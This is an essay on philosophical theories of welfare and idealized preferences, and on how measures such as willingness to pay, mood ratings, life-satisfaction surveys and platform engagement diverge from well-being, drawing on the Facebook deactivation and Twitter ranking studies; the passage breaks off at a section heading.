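# Idealized and Measured Welfare: Defining Good Outcomes Before Optimizing for Them

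## What it means to define a good outcome before pursuing it

Welfare, or well-being, is what is good for a person in itself. Money and medicine can raise a person's welfare, but they are means to it, not part of it. Philosophers have argued about the nature of welfare since antiquity, and a branch of economics studies it. Anyone who tries to improve other people's lives relies on some view of welfare, even if they have never written it down.

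Suppose a video service has to decide what to recommend to a viewer one evening. It can predict from its logs that she will watch two hours of shows about home-renovation disasters if they are offered. But in a recent survey, she said that she would rather watch documentaries and that most evenings she wished she had stopped earlier. The engineers could build a ranking system to raise either her viewing time or her survey score, and it would probably raise whichever they chose. They must first decide which one is worth raising, because the system needs a target before it can optimize anything. A health agency dividing its budget between hip replacements and treatment for depression faces the same problem, with more at stake.

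### Three questions

The engineers need to know what welfare is, what evidence of it they have in this viewer's case, and which quantity their system should optimize. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. An engineer might believe that welfare is pleasure and that survey answers are the best available evidence of pleasure, and still refuse to optimize the survey score, because a system rewarded for high scores could get them by surveying only contented viewers.

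*Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) traces how welfare economists came to define welfare as something they had first used as evidence of it. In 1920, A. C. Pigou held that welfare consists of states of consciousness. He needed something he could measure, so he proposed to relate those states to money, and he saw that the link had to run through desire. What people will pay for a thing indicates how much they want it, which in turn indicates something about the satisfaction it will bring. Later economists dropped the part about consciousness and defined welfare as getting what one prefers.

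Suppose a man pays forty pounds for a herbal pill that does nothing. For Pigou, the payment is a misleading measure of the man's welfare, because he never gets the satisfaction he expected. An economist who equates welfare with the preferences revealed by purchases would find no error. This later view may still be right. John Harsanyi, one of its best-known advocates, explicitly defended it as a philosophical principle that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for him. But that principle is a claim about what welfare is, so it needs its own argument, and the ease of recording purchases doesn't support it.

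Measures of well-being often disagree with one another, and a researcher needs some prior idea of well-being to say which of them are wrong. Some scientists who study well-being would still say that the definition can wait. *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being* (2022) surveys their position, which it labels evidence-based. They would gather direct measures of well-being, find out what they correlate with, and trust the ones that behave as researchers predicted. The complaint behind this position, which the paper also records, is fair. A health agency has to set this year's budget even though philosophers have failed to agree about welfare for thousands of years.

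One of the paper's examples is the U-index, which Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger proposed as a basis for judging policies. It measures the proportion of time people spend in an unpleasant state, and its practical advantage is that nobody has to rate how strong a feeling is. But anyone who ranks policies by the U-index has already assumed that unpleasant time is what counts, which no correlation could establish. By that standard, a hard but absorbing year spent writing a novel may look like a bad one. The argument shows that scientists need some account of welfare behind a measure, but a rough account that several theories share might be enough to rule out a bad measure.

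### Hedonism, desire and the objective list

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, and *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) briefly defines each. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in pleasurable experience. The best reason to agree with them is that it is hard to see how anything could make a person's life better or worse for her if it never reached her experience. On this view, health and friendship matter because of how it feels to live with or without them. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that could give a person any experiences she liked, such as writing a great book or making a friend, while she floated in a tank without knowing it. If the experiences were pleasant enough, a hedonist has to say that a lifetime in the tank would be best for her.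 Many people can't accept that, because they want to have friends, not just feel as if they do.

Desire theories hold that getting what she wants is good for a person. In the standard versions, a desire is fulfilled when the wanted thing happens, whether or not she feels any satisfaction. Peter Railton gave the main reason for this view, which is that whatever is good for a person must have some connection with what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. But people want many things that hardly affect their own lives. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with what seems to be a fatal disease, wanting him to be cured, and never hearing of him again. If the stranger recovers, the simple theory has to count this as a benefit to Parfit because he got what he wanted. Desire theorists can reply that only desires about one's own life count, though Greaves and Lederman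 admit that where to draw that line is a subtle matter.

An objective-list theory names several things that are good for people, such as understanding, accomplishment, close relationships and freedom. Pleasure may be on the list too, but the theory is objective because the other items count whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them. The theory is most persuasive when a person is content and gets everything he wants, yet still seems to be missing something. John Rawls described a gifted man whose one aim in life is to count blades of grass. If his life is going less well for him than it might, neither his pleasures nor his desires explain why. The main objection concerns people who don't care about the listed goods. Heathwood points out that nearly everyone wants friendship and knowledge, which would make them look like universal goods even if they were good for people only because people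 want them. If we imagine someone with no interest in them at all, it is much harder to believe that he benefits from having them.

### From desire to idealized preference

When a person wants something that is bad for him, a hedonist can say that it brought him less pleasure than he expected, and an objective-list theorist can say that it isn't on the list of goods. Desire theorists have no standard outside desire, so they have to explain the mistake in terms of desires alone. In Heathwood's example, a man longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so disregarding desires for mere means doesn't solve the problem. Most desire theorists respond by idealizing. They say that what is good for the man is what he would want if he knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts, including what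 the cherries would do to him.

Greaves and Lederman give a more everyday case, in which Ahmed wants to catch the seven o'clock train and believes he has to leave home at six. In fact he could leave at half past six and still catch it, and he would rather have the extra half-hour at home. He prefers leaving at six, but no sensible theory says that leaving at six is better for him. They also consider someone who prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. Her welfare can't increase at every step around that circle, so a theory that derives welfare from preferences has to use the preferences she would have after reasoning her way out of the circle.

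Both cases concern preferences. The literature uses that word rather than "desire" because a preference compares two things. A theory that only counted fulfilled desires would treat a good job and a new bicycle as equal benefits, since each fulfills one desire. But if a person would rather have the job and no bicycle than the bicycle and no job, her preference shows that the job matters more to her.

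The idealized theory must limit the better-informed person to non-evaluative facts, because if that person also knew which things were worth wanting, the theory would implicitly rely on an objective list. Greaves and Lederman therefore rule out any test of rationality that presupposes, for instance, that counting grass is worthless. As a result, Rawls's man may learn every non-evaluative fact and still go on counting grass.

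Not every desire theorist accepts the remedy. Heathwood has argued that the simple theory can already handle the case of the pie. Eating it is good for the man in itself but bad for him overall, because the reaction frustrates many of his other desires, such as not feeling sick and going on a hike. This account handles mistakes about consequences well, without having to guess what a better-informed man would want. It helps less with the viewer at ten at night, who wants to keep watching and also wants to be someone who goes to bed. The strength of her desires might settle that conflict for tonight, but it may not settle it in the way she would endorse. Much of the appeal of idealization is the hope of working out what she would endorse.

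"What the viewer prefers" can mean several things. Her revealed preference is the ranking of options that an observer infers from her choices. Her stated preference is the ranking she reports when asked. Her idealized preference is the ranking she would have under specified better conditions. For Harsanyi, those conditions were having all the relevant facts, reasoning with the greatest possible care, and being in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

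A person's choices, stated preferences and fully informed preferences can all differ. In a post on the web forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author describe a person who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. An observer who saw only her choice would conclude that she prefers drinking what is in the glass to leaving it. Her stated preference depends on the wording of the question. If someone asks what she would like, she says water, but if someone points at the glass and asks whether she wants it, she says yes. With full information, she would leave the glass alone.

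Economists often stipulate that "preference" means a disposition to choose. Greaves and Lederman instead use the word in its ordinary sense, in which a preference is an attitude. In an example they take from the economist Kenneth Arrow, someone who is ill can prefer to be well even though no choice open to her would make her well. A health agency that relied only on choices would have no record of that preference.

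### What reflection is for

Hedonists and objective-list theorists have their own reasons to care what people think after reflection. A hedonist can ask the viewer to look back and compare her evenings, because she remembers them and may be better able on Sunday afternoon than at ten on Tuesday night to tell which ones she enjoyed. An objective-list theorist can ask thoughtful people what belongs on the list, or how much friendship a particular life contains. Both theorists treat these judgments as evidence that can be wrong.

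Reflection has a larger role in an idealized desire theory because it helps ground value instead of only tracking it. An attitude grounds a value if it makes something valuable, and tracks a value if it only detects one that exists independently. Similarly, a club committee's vote makes someone a member, while the secretary's list only records who the members are and can be wrong. Spinoza took the grounding view when he wrote that we judge things good because we desire them, rather than desiring them because we judge them good.

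Suppose the video service pays a hundred viewers to spend a weekend thinking about what they want to watch. They settle on documentaries, and a month later they are bored. A hedonist, who judges a method by how reliably it identifies what brings pleasure, will conclude that the weekend was a poor method and look for a better one. Someone who thinks that informed preferences ground welfare can't treat the boredom as direct proof that the viewers chose wrongly. She can say that the weekend didn't meet her conditions for an informed preference, because the viewers didn't know how the documentaries would feel to watch. But if they did know and chose documentaries anyway, then on her view documentaries are what is good for them, even though they are bored. Her choice of conditions helps determine what the good is, and she has no independent answer to check it against.

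### Why "make good moves" is not an instruction

The LessWrong post discusses coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, where those wishes agree. The post compares this proposal with ideal advisor theories, which define a person's good as what a fully informed version of that person would want for her. In a comment on the post, a writer who is apparently Yudkowsky uses chess to explain why AI designers need a standard that a machine can compute or at least approximate. Ideal advisor theories appeal to him because they seem to describe such a procedure.

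Suppose a programmer wants to write a chess program, and a philosophy student advises him to have it make good moves. When the programmer asks what a good move is, the student says that it is wise and highly informed, and that nobody will later find it to have been bad. This is true, but it doesn't help him write the program. He needs a definition such as "a good move is one that, combined with the opponent's replies, leads to a position that a mechanical test identifies as won." He still can't compute the best move, because the tree of possible games is far too large, but he can start approximating it because he now has a definition of it.

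Chess also separates the questions that the engineers conflated. Checkmate defines winning, while looking ahead provides evidence about whether a position is winning. A simple program might use the value of the pieces on the board as its working target, and it will sometimes capture a rook and then get checkmated. Unlike winning in chess, welfare has no rulebook that defines it, and that difference matters most here. The comparison shows what form a definition of welfare has to take, but it doesn't supply one.

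In his 2004 essay on the proposal, Yudkowsky called what we want the easiest part of the problem to explain. He compared it to giving one's reasons for flying to London, which is easier than explaining a Boeing 747. Even so, a pilot needs a destination as specific as "London" rather than "somewhere pleasant".

A usable definition of welfare must specify which experiences or attitudes count. If it appeals to idealized preferences, it must specify how much information the person gets, how she reasons, and when the process stops. The phrase "what she would want on reflection" leaves all three open, and the answer may depend on them. A viewer may want documentaries after a night's sleep, but after a year at film school she may want something she has never heard of. The definition must also connect this standard to something observable, or engineers can't tell whether a new version of the ranking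 comes closer to it than the old one.

When a decision affects more than one person, the specification needs some way to compare their gains. Greaves and Lederman stress that separate preference rankings for each person, even complete ones, don't obviously determine whether one person's gain is larger than another's. The health agency can't choose between treating hip problems and treating depression without such a comparison.

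A definition of a good outcome should also leave room for revision. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's proposal, asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had been forced to program a powerful AI. Their own best definition of a good society would have bound everyone after them to their mistakes. Telling the AI to work out what is right would have been no better, because that isn't yet a question a machine can compute. They would have needed to specify a procedure for replacing their judgments with later, wiser ones.

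A specification doesn't have to meet the same standard as a philosophical definition. As crazy88 and the co-author observe, a theory of what it is for something to be good for a person has to give a plausible answer in every case, whereas a method for finding out what is good for her only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. The accuracy required depends on what the optimizer will do with the result. A ranking of videos can contain errors that would be unacceptable in a health budget.

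Anyone defining a good outcome should first check what existing measures record, then choose the conditions under which a person's preferences count and test whether that standard survives objections. They should then estimate those preferences from inconsistent choices or through deliberation, perhaps with the help of AI, and decide whose deliberation counts and for how much. They can set a target only after these steps, and they will also need to check the results of pursuing it.

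## Checking what existing welfare measures record

Suppose a woman spends two free hours one evening scrolling through a social media feed for 90 minutes, watching a film for 20 and talking to her sister on the phone for 10. During each activity, she uses an app to rate how much she is enjoying it, from 0 to 10. The next day, she records in the app how glad she is to have spent time on each.

| Activity | Minutes | Enjoyment at the time | Next-day endorsement |
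|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 90 | 5 | 3 |
| Film | 20 | 7 | 6 |
| Phone call | 10 | 6 | 9 |

The feed ranks first on time, the film on enjoyment and the call on endorsement. Even a designer who cares only about enjoyment must choose between the rate and the total, because the film ranks first per minute but the feed ranks first overall (90 minutes at 5 comes to 450 points, against 140 for the film and 60 for the call). All of these numbers may be accurate, but each equals her welfare only if a further claim is true, and that claim differs for each measure.

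### Choices and willingness to pay

Economists collect data on people's choices from sales records, surveys about imagined purchases, and experiments with real money. They often summarize these choices as willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get something, or willingness to accept, the least she would take to go without it. Using money lets economists compare very different goods on one scale, and people have a reason to think before they spend it.

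Choices measure welfare only if people always choose what they prefer and are always better off for getting it. The man who bought the useless herbal pill wasn't better off, because he had a false belief. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo gives a more troubling case that involves no mistake. Someone may prefer to take on a harm in another person's place, knowing exactly what will happen, but she still ends up worse off.

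He develops the point with an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Jill would like wine with dinner, but she drinks water because she promised her husband that she would stay sober. Fanciullo says she has a genuine preference for wine, which depends on what attracts or repels her, and a behavioral preference for water, which includes every motive that moved her. Choices reveal behavioral preferences, but he thinks genuine ones are more closely connected to welfare. Someone could reply that Jill wants to be a person who keeps her word, so the water is better for her. Even if that's right, an observer who sees only that she drinks water can't tell whether she chose it for pleasure or out of duty.

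Willingness to pay also depends on how much money a person has. A rich patient may offer a thousand pounds for pain relief, while a poor patient in more pain can offer only fifty. The sums would match the gains in welfare only if a pound mattered equally to both.

A welfare measure based on people's choices looks doubtful when they struggle against those choices. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, mention a smoker who keeps trying to quit and failing. A program that assumed people choose optimally, apart from some random noise, might classify smoking as his true preference.

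### Momentary feeling

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued that economists had been using the word "utility" for two things. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choice, and economists infer it from what she chooses. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels as it happens, which is closer to what Jeremy Bentham meant by the word. If people always chose what would feel best, the two would give the same ranking of outcomes.

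Kahneman and three colleagues tested this in 1993 with cold water. In one trial, 32 participants held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 degrees Celsius, for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenters slowly warmed it to 15 degrees, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 participants chose the longer one. It contained all the pain of the shorter trial plus another 30 seconds of discomfort, so for them it had higher decision utility but lower experienced utility. Kahneman's explanation was that people remember how an experience ended and largely ignore how long it lasted.

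The experiment was small and involved only minor pain. One could also argue that the participants made no mistake, because a better ending is worth something in itself. But anyone who argues this must give up the idea that the value of an experience is the sum of its moments.

Researchers collect momentary feelings by sending people prompts at random times of day, or by having them divide the previous day into episodes and rate each one. They then multiply each rating by the length of the episode and add up the results. The total equals welfare only if hedonism is true. The points on the scale must also be evenly spaced, so that two minutes at 4 are worth one minute at 8, and researchers need some way to combine feelings that occur together, such as a parent's joy and exhaustion.

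Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones studied whether people would choose what they expected to make them happier. For *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), they surveyed about 2,700 people in three samples. One scenario compared a job that paid $80,000 and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep with one that paid $140,000 but left time for only six. Respondents said which job they thought would make them happier and which they thought they would choose. Averaged across all the scenarios, the two answers agreed 83 percent of the time.

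That's much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, and it gives some support to economists who treat happiness surveys as a rough guide to what people want. But the choices were hypothetical, and the exceptions followed a pattern. Respondents' expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped predict their choices, even after the researchers accounted for expected happiness. A hedonist can call the exceptions mistakes, while a desire theorist can say that people care about more than being happy, and the survey doesn't settle which of them is right.

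### Life satisfaction

A life-satisfaction survey typically asks people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, on a scale from 0 to 10. It is cheap, and governments can repeat it every year. Unlike a price or a mood rating, it lets each person decide how much her work matters compared with her marriage. For her answer to equal her welfare, she has to consider her whole life and weigh its parts in a way she would stand by. She also has to turn that judgment into a number the same way everyone else does, and do it the same way next year.

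People's answers to survey questions about their well-being can change for reasons unrelated to their lives. In *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (2012), the economist Angus Deaton studied a daily survey that at one point included political questions just before the question on how people rated their lives. When the survey company removed the political questions, these ratings changed by far more than they had in the worst months of the financial crisis.

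Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a more basic objection in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Many surveys offer only a few ranked answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", and don't record how far apart those answers are, so the average depends on the scores a researcher assigns to them. Suppose everyone in one town is pretty happy, while in a second town half the people are not too happy and half are very happy. If the researcher scores the answers 1, 2 and 3, the towns have the same average. With scores of 1, 2 and 5, the second town's average is higher, and with scores of 1, 4 and 5, the first town's is.

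Researchers often respond with a statistical model in which happiness follows a bell curve and people's answers show which part of the curve they are on. Bond and Lang showed that comparing two groups' averages this way works only if happiness is equally spread out in both. Suppose the model gives group A an average of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0 (a measure of how widely people differ), and group B an average of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 1.2, so group A looks happier. Replacing each person's level x with e^x stretches the top of the scale but keeps everyone in the same order. For a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s, the new average is e^(m + s²/2). That is about 4.48 for group A and 4.57 for group B, so group B now looks happier. Both versions fit the survey answers equally well. Bond and Lang reversed the standard result in each of nine well-known areas of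 happiness research, using stretches they considered plausible.

One reply is to compare medians, as Le-Yu Chen and colleagues argued in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2022). Stretching a scale doesn't change who is in the middle, so group A still has the happier median person. But a median doesn't measure how miserable the least happy people are, and a health agency may care about them most.

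Another reply is to look for evidence of how people space their answers on the scale. In *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald used about 700,000 observations from surveys that had followed people in three countries for years. People who gave lower ratings were more likely to leave their jobs, partners or neighborhoods later, and the relationship was nearly linear. If each step down the scale makes leaving more likely by about the same amount, people may be spacing their answers evenly. That inference assumes that the chance of leaving rises evenly with unhappiness, which nobody can check directly. In *Happy Times* (2023), Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer used response times instead, on the theory that people answer faster when they are far from the border between two answers. They rejected the usual assumptions in some cases but found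 the conventional models broadly sound.

These replies make reversals that require extreme stretching of the scale less worrying, but they don't show that people use the scale in the same way, and Bond and Lang's tests consistently rejected that assumption. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, defend the principle that two people with the same attributes and the same preferences are equally well off. If two such people, equally healthy, rich and cheerful, rate their lives at 6 and 8, by this principle the gap reflects how they use the scale, not how well off they are.

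### Multi-item indices

An index combines several answers or circumstances into one score, which reduces the effect of any single badly worded question. An objective-list theorist can also include health or education whether or not people mention them. The designer has to decide what to include and how much each item counts. Adler and Decancq note that describing people's circumstances more fully makes an index more accurate but harder to use, and that researchers have no rigorous method for balancing the two.

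The weights determine how an index settles trade-offs. Suppose an index gives equal weight to health and income, and a policy raises Philippe's income while making his health slightly worse. His score goes up, even though he would gladly give back the money for his old health. Adler and Decancq call an index preference-based only if it ranks any two bundles of circumstances for a person exactly as that person does. An official who gives Philippe the higher score is replacing his judgment about his own life with hers, which Adler and Decancq think violates his autonomy. An objective-list theorist might accept this criticism and reply that Philippe can be wrong about his life.

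Even Adler and Decancq would "launder" Philippe's preferences before deferring to them. Laundering mostly means idealizing, and Adler and Decancq take no position on how far it should go. So even an index meant to respect preferences depends on the idealized standard.

Cronbach's alpha, a statistic often reported with an index, measures how closely the index's items correlate. A high value is not evidence that the index measures welfare. Questions about feeling happy, depressed and anxious will score well because they all concern mood. Friendship, freedom and physical health may correlate much less closely, but an index of them could cover more of what is good for a person.

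### Engagement on digital services

Online services record what their users do. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether a user would reply to it, retweet it or stay on it for at least two minutes. Such data are easy to collect and cover every user, whereas few people fill in surveys. But engagement equals welfare only if people keep using what is good for them and stop when it is no longer good.

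Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest finishes a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably be a kindness. Their mathematical model assumes that the platform is trying to benefit its users but can see only how long they stay.

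In the model, a user's decisions come from two parts of her mind. "System 2" is thoughtful and looks ahead, while "system 1" is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen. She views items one after another:

- While she still wants to be there, each item is worth v on average to system 2.
- Each item also costs her W, the value of what she could be doing elsewhere.
- After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q.
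- Each item has a probability p of triggering system 1, which then takes the next item whether or not system 2 wants it. The paper calls p "moreishness".

Her visit has two phases. Until system 2 has had enough, she views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, she stays only for as long as system 1 keeps reaching for more, which lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and she loses W on each of them. Adding the phases together gives two formulas:

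Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Considered benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness increases the first quantity and reduces the second. With W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8, system 2 wants five items on average.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Considered benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |

When p reaches about 0.91, she views 15 items and gets no benefit. Beyond that point, system 2 expects a visit to do her more harm than good, so she stops opening the app. An engineer who kept making the content more moreish would see sessions grow steadily until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting that maximizes session length leaves the user with zero benefit.

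The same session length can also come from good content. If p is 0 and q is 8/9, the user again views nine items on average, but her considered benefit is 18 instead of 6. The engineer can't tell from session length alone which of these users he has.

Content that appeals to impulse may also be better content. If v rises along with p, so that v = 3 + p, the benefit rises from 10 at p = 0 to 11.5 at p = 0.5, then falls back to 10 at p = 0.8 and to 5.5 at p = 0.9. A platform that removed everything that appeals to impulse would then make its users worse off. Time spent can also fail to track benefit for reasons other than impulse. For example, someone can keep watching a long series of instructional videos because she still hasn't learned what a single short one could have taught her.

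Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to learn what kind of content a platform has. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming. A platform could also ask users how much of their time on it they regret, but it shouldn't simply minimize regretted time, because that would also be zero if nobody visited.

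The model shows what could happen, but the paper doesn't estimate how often it does. The model also assumes that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones. That's plausible for a person who has eaten a whole bowl of chips, but less obvious for an anxious, overworked person whose system 2 judgment is always that she hasn't earned a rest.

### What happened when people left Facebook

If engagement tracked welfare closely, people who stopped using a service they used every day would feel worse. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, before the 2018 midterm elections in the United States. They recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much each would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks. They then randomly chose some of the 61 percent who asked for less than $102 and paid them to deactivate.

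People who deactivated Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their self-reported well-being was 0.09 standard deviations higher on the researchers' index. They also knew less about the news and held less polarized political views. After the experiment, they continued to use Facebook less than before and put a lower price on it.

Allcott and colleagues take the lower price as a sign that traditional calculations may overstate how much consumers gain from Facebook. Users may have overestimated how much they would miss it. But they may also have lost the habit or found other ways to keep in touch, in which case each price could have been accurate when they gave it.

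*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election in partnership with Meta, which owns both platforms. The experiment included many of the same questions. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27 percent could earn $150 by staying off it for six weeks. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week, so everyone experienced deactivation and the comparison measured the effect of five more weeks.

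Participants said how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious. The researchers scored the answers from 0 for "never" to 4 for "all of the time", reversed the scores for depression and anxiety, and averaged the three into an index. The index improved by 0.060 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and 0.041 for those who left Instagram. Only the Facebook result still met the researchers' significance threshold after they adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested.

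These effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of mood to about the 52nd, while the average psychological intervention in a review the paper cites achieved 0.27. The scoring treats the step from "never" to "rarely" as equal to the step from "often" to "all of the time", the kind of assumption Bond and Lang questioned. Everyone in the study had agreed to leave the platforms for $25 a week, so the study excluded the people who valued them most.

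Participants moved most of the time they saved on Facebook, and all of the time they saved on Instagram, to other apps. The experiment therefore compares Facebook and Instagram mainly with other phone use, and provides little evidence about the effects of less screen time. It also can't show what would happen if everyone left at once. Someone might need to be paid to leave a network where her friends arrange their parties, yet be happy if the whole network closed.

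People wanted money to leave Facebook but felt slightly better once they had left, so a measure based on choices and a measure based on mood give opposite results. An economist therefore can't treat the price a person asks as a forecast of how she'll feel. This doesn't prove that using Facebook was a mistake, because a person can accept a slightly worse mood in return for news or photographs of her grandchildren.

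### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated preferences one tweet at a time. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them. The researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Users saw all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Because the second set also came from accounts the users had chosen to follow, their choice of accounts couldn't by itself explain differences between the two sets.

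Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the recent list. Experiments inside Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm ranked their tweets, so for political tweets, the ranking that increased time spent was the one users rated lower.

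The algorithm's tweets made users feel angrier (by 0.27 standard deviations), sadder, and more anxious, but also happier (by 0.12 standard deviations). A designer who wanted to maximize good feelings would have to decide how much happiness makes up for a given amount of anger before she could say which list was better.

The researchers also built a third list from the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's list, largely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's list. Milli and colleagues warn that such a ranking could reinforce what people already believe, though they had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of those. Their participants were also younger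 and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Someone who would rather not read insults about her own party may well be right about what is good for her this evening, but the researchers didn't ask whether users would still want the list after thinking about what it leaves out.

### Why next-day endorsement is still a measurement

Of the three columns in the table, next-day endorsement seems closest to what the woman would want on reflection. By then she has stopped scrolling and can compare all of the evening's activities. Someone who wanted to avoid philosophical questions about idealization might propose defining her good as whatever she endorses the next day.

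Lyngs and colleagues explore a similar proposal in an invented conversation at a technology company whose product guides its users through their daily lives. One executive wants to combine engagement with occasional questions about whether users are doing what they most want to do. A colleague objects that people often regret what they wanted at the time, and proposes instead to minimize the regret users feel when they look back carefully. The company's ethicist replies that people who regret one life might have regretted another even more, and that people with no regrets may not know what they missed.

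The woman's ratings have the same weakness. She gave the feed a 3, but she doesn't know how the evening would have gone without it. Perhaps she was too tired for a longer call, and without the feed she would have spent the time worrying about work. Her 9 for the call doesn't show that she wanted 90 minutes of it, either. She may have enjoyed talking to her sister for ten minutes because they stopped before they started arguing.

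Her answers also depend on when and how the app asks. She might rate the feed higher if the question mentioned relaxation, or lower if she thought her sister might see the answer. Lyngs and colleagues point out that nobody has settled which moment counts, or whether to use an average over a day, a week or a year. They quote a definition of a good outcome as one that the chooser "is (or would be) satisfied with in retrospect", once she has the most relevant knowledge and experience. An app can record whether she is satisfied now, but not whether she would be if she knew more.

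Suppose she learns a week later that she had talked over her sister, who was trying to tell her about an illness during the call. She now rates the call at 4. The app recorded both ratings correctly, and she gave each one honestly at the time. The designer needs to know what information her considered view should include before he can say which rating is closer to it. He might call the 4 better informed, but she may change her rating again once she hears that her sister was glad of the distraction.

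## Choosing the conditions under which a person's preferences count

The woman who rated her evening might never learn of her sister's illness. She would go on being glad of the call, and an app that checked for regret would detect none. Her lack of regret would prove little, because, as the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed in *Methods of Ethics*, some conduct changes what a person wants, so that he comes to prefer his lesser good to his greater one. He may never regret it, and may die as contented as a pig when he could have been something better. Sidgwick considered moving the test back to the time of the choice, defining a person's good as what he would want now if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him.

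Most later proposals keep this outline but differ over how to improve the person before consulting him. These differences matter to a designer because the same wish may count under one proposal but not another.

### From Mill's judges to Harsanyi's true preferences

John Stuart Mill had earlier used informed preference for a narrower purpose. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he proposed deciding which of two pleasures is more valuable by consulting people who had experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not out of a sense of duty, it is the better pleasure. Mill's test doesn't change the person whose good is in question. If a man has only ever heard music-hall songs, people who know both songs and opera judge between them. These judges have the advantage of existing and being able to answer questions, but they may have tastes that the man doesn't share and would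 never acquire. Mill was also a hedonist, so it is natural to read the judges' preferences as evidence of a pleasure's value rather than as what makes it valuable.

Sidgwick's definition counts what a person would want if he had foresight. Heathwood quotes a passage in which Sidgwick required the forecast to be "emotional as well as intellectual". A man who longs to be famous has to know that strangers will interrupt his dinners and feel in advance how tired of it he will become. The definition doesn't change his tastes, temperament or impatience. Sidgwick considered only what a man wants for himself, not what he wants benevolently for others, and he didn't ultimately endorse the definition.

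In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls had the person choose among plans for a whole life. The person reviews the relevant facts, imagines carrying out each plan, and chooses the one that would best realize his more fundamental desires. Passing wants count only if they have a place in the plan. Rawls also thought that a rational person cares equally about every part of his life, so he would not prefer a pleasure just because it comes sooner. This process does not change the person's fundamental desires, even if his strongest is to count blades of grass.

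Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), let the fundamental desires change as well. In his procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when it bears on what he wants, while nobody praises, scolds or rewards him. Brandt called a desire rational if it survived this process. A woman who went hungry as a child might feel compelled to finish everything on her plate. Reminding herself at each meal that her cupboard was full might make the compulsion fade, which would show that it was never rational. If it persisted, Brandt would have to count it as rational, whatever its origin. He also limited the information to what the science of the day and publicly available evidence support, so the person is well informed but not omniscient.

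John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences a person acts on from his "true" preferences, which are those he would have if he knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. The last condition goes beyond Sidgwick's requirement of foresight. A man who has just lost his job might know everything relevant and reason correctly, yet want to sell his house by Friday. Harsanyi would count what the man would want once he was calm. The man's settled tastes would still count unless the facts or his own reasoning changed them, and he wouldn't need the repeated exposure to the facts that Brandt relied on.

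### Why Railton turned the idealized self into an advisor

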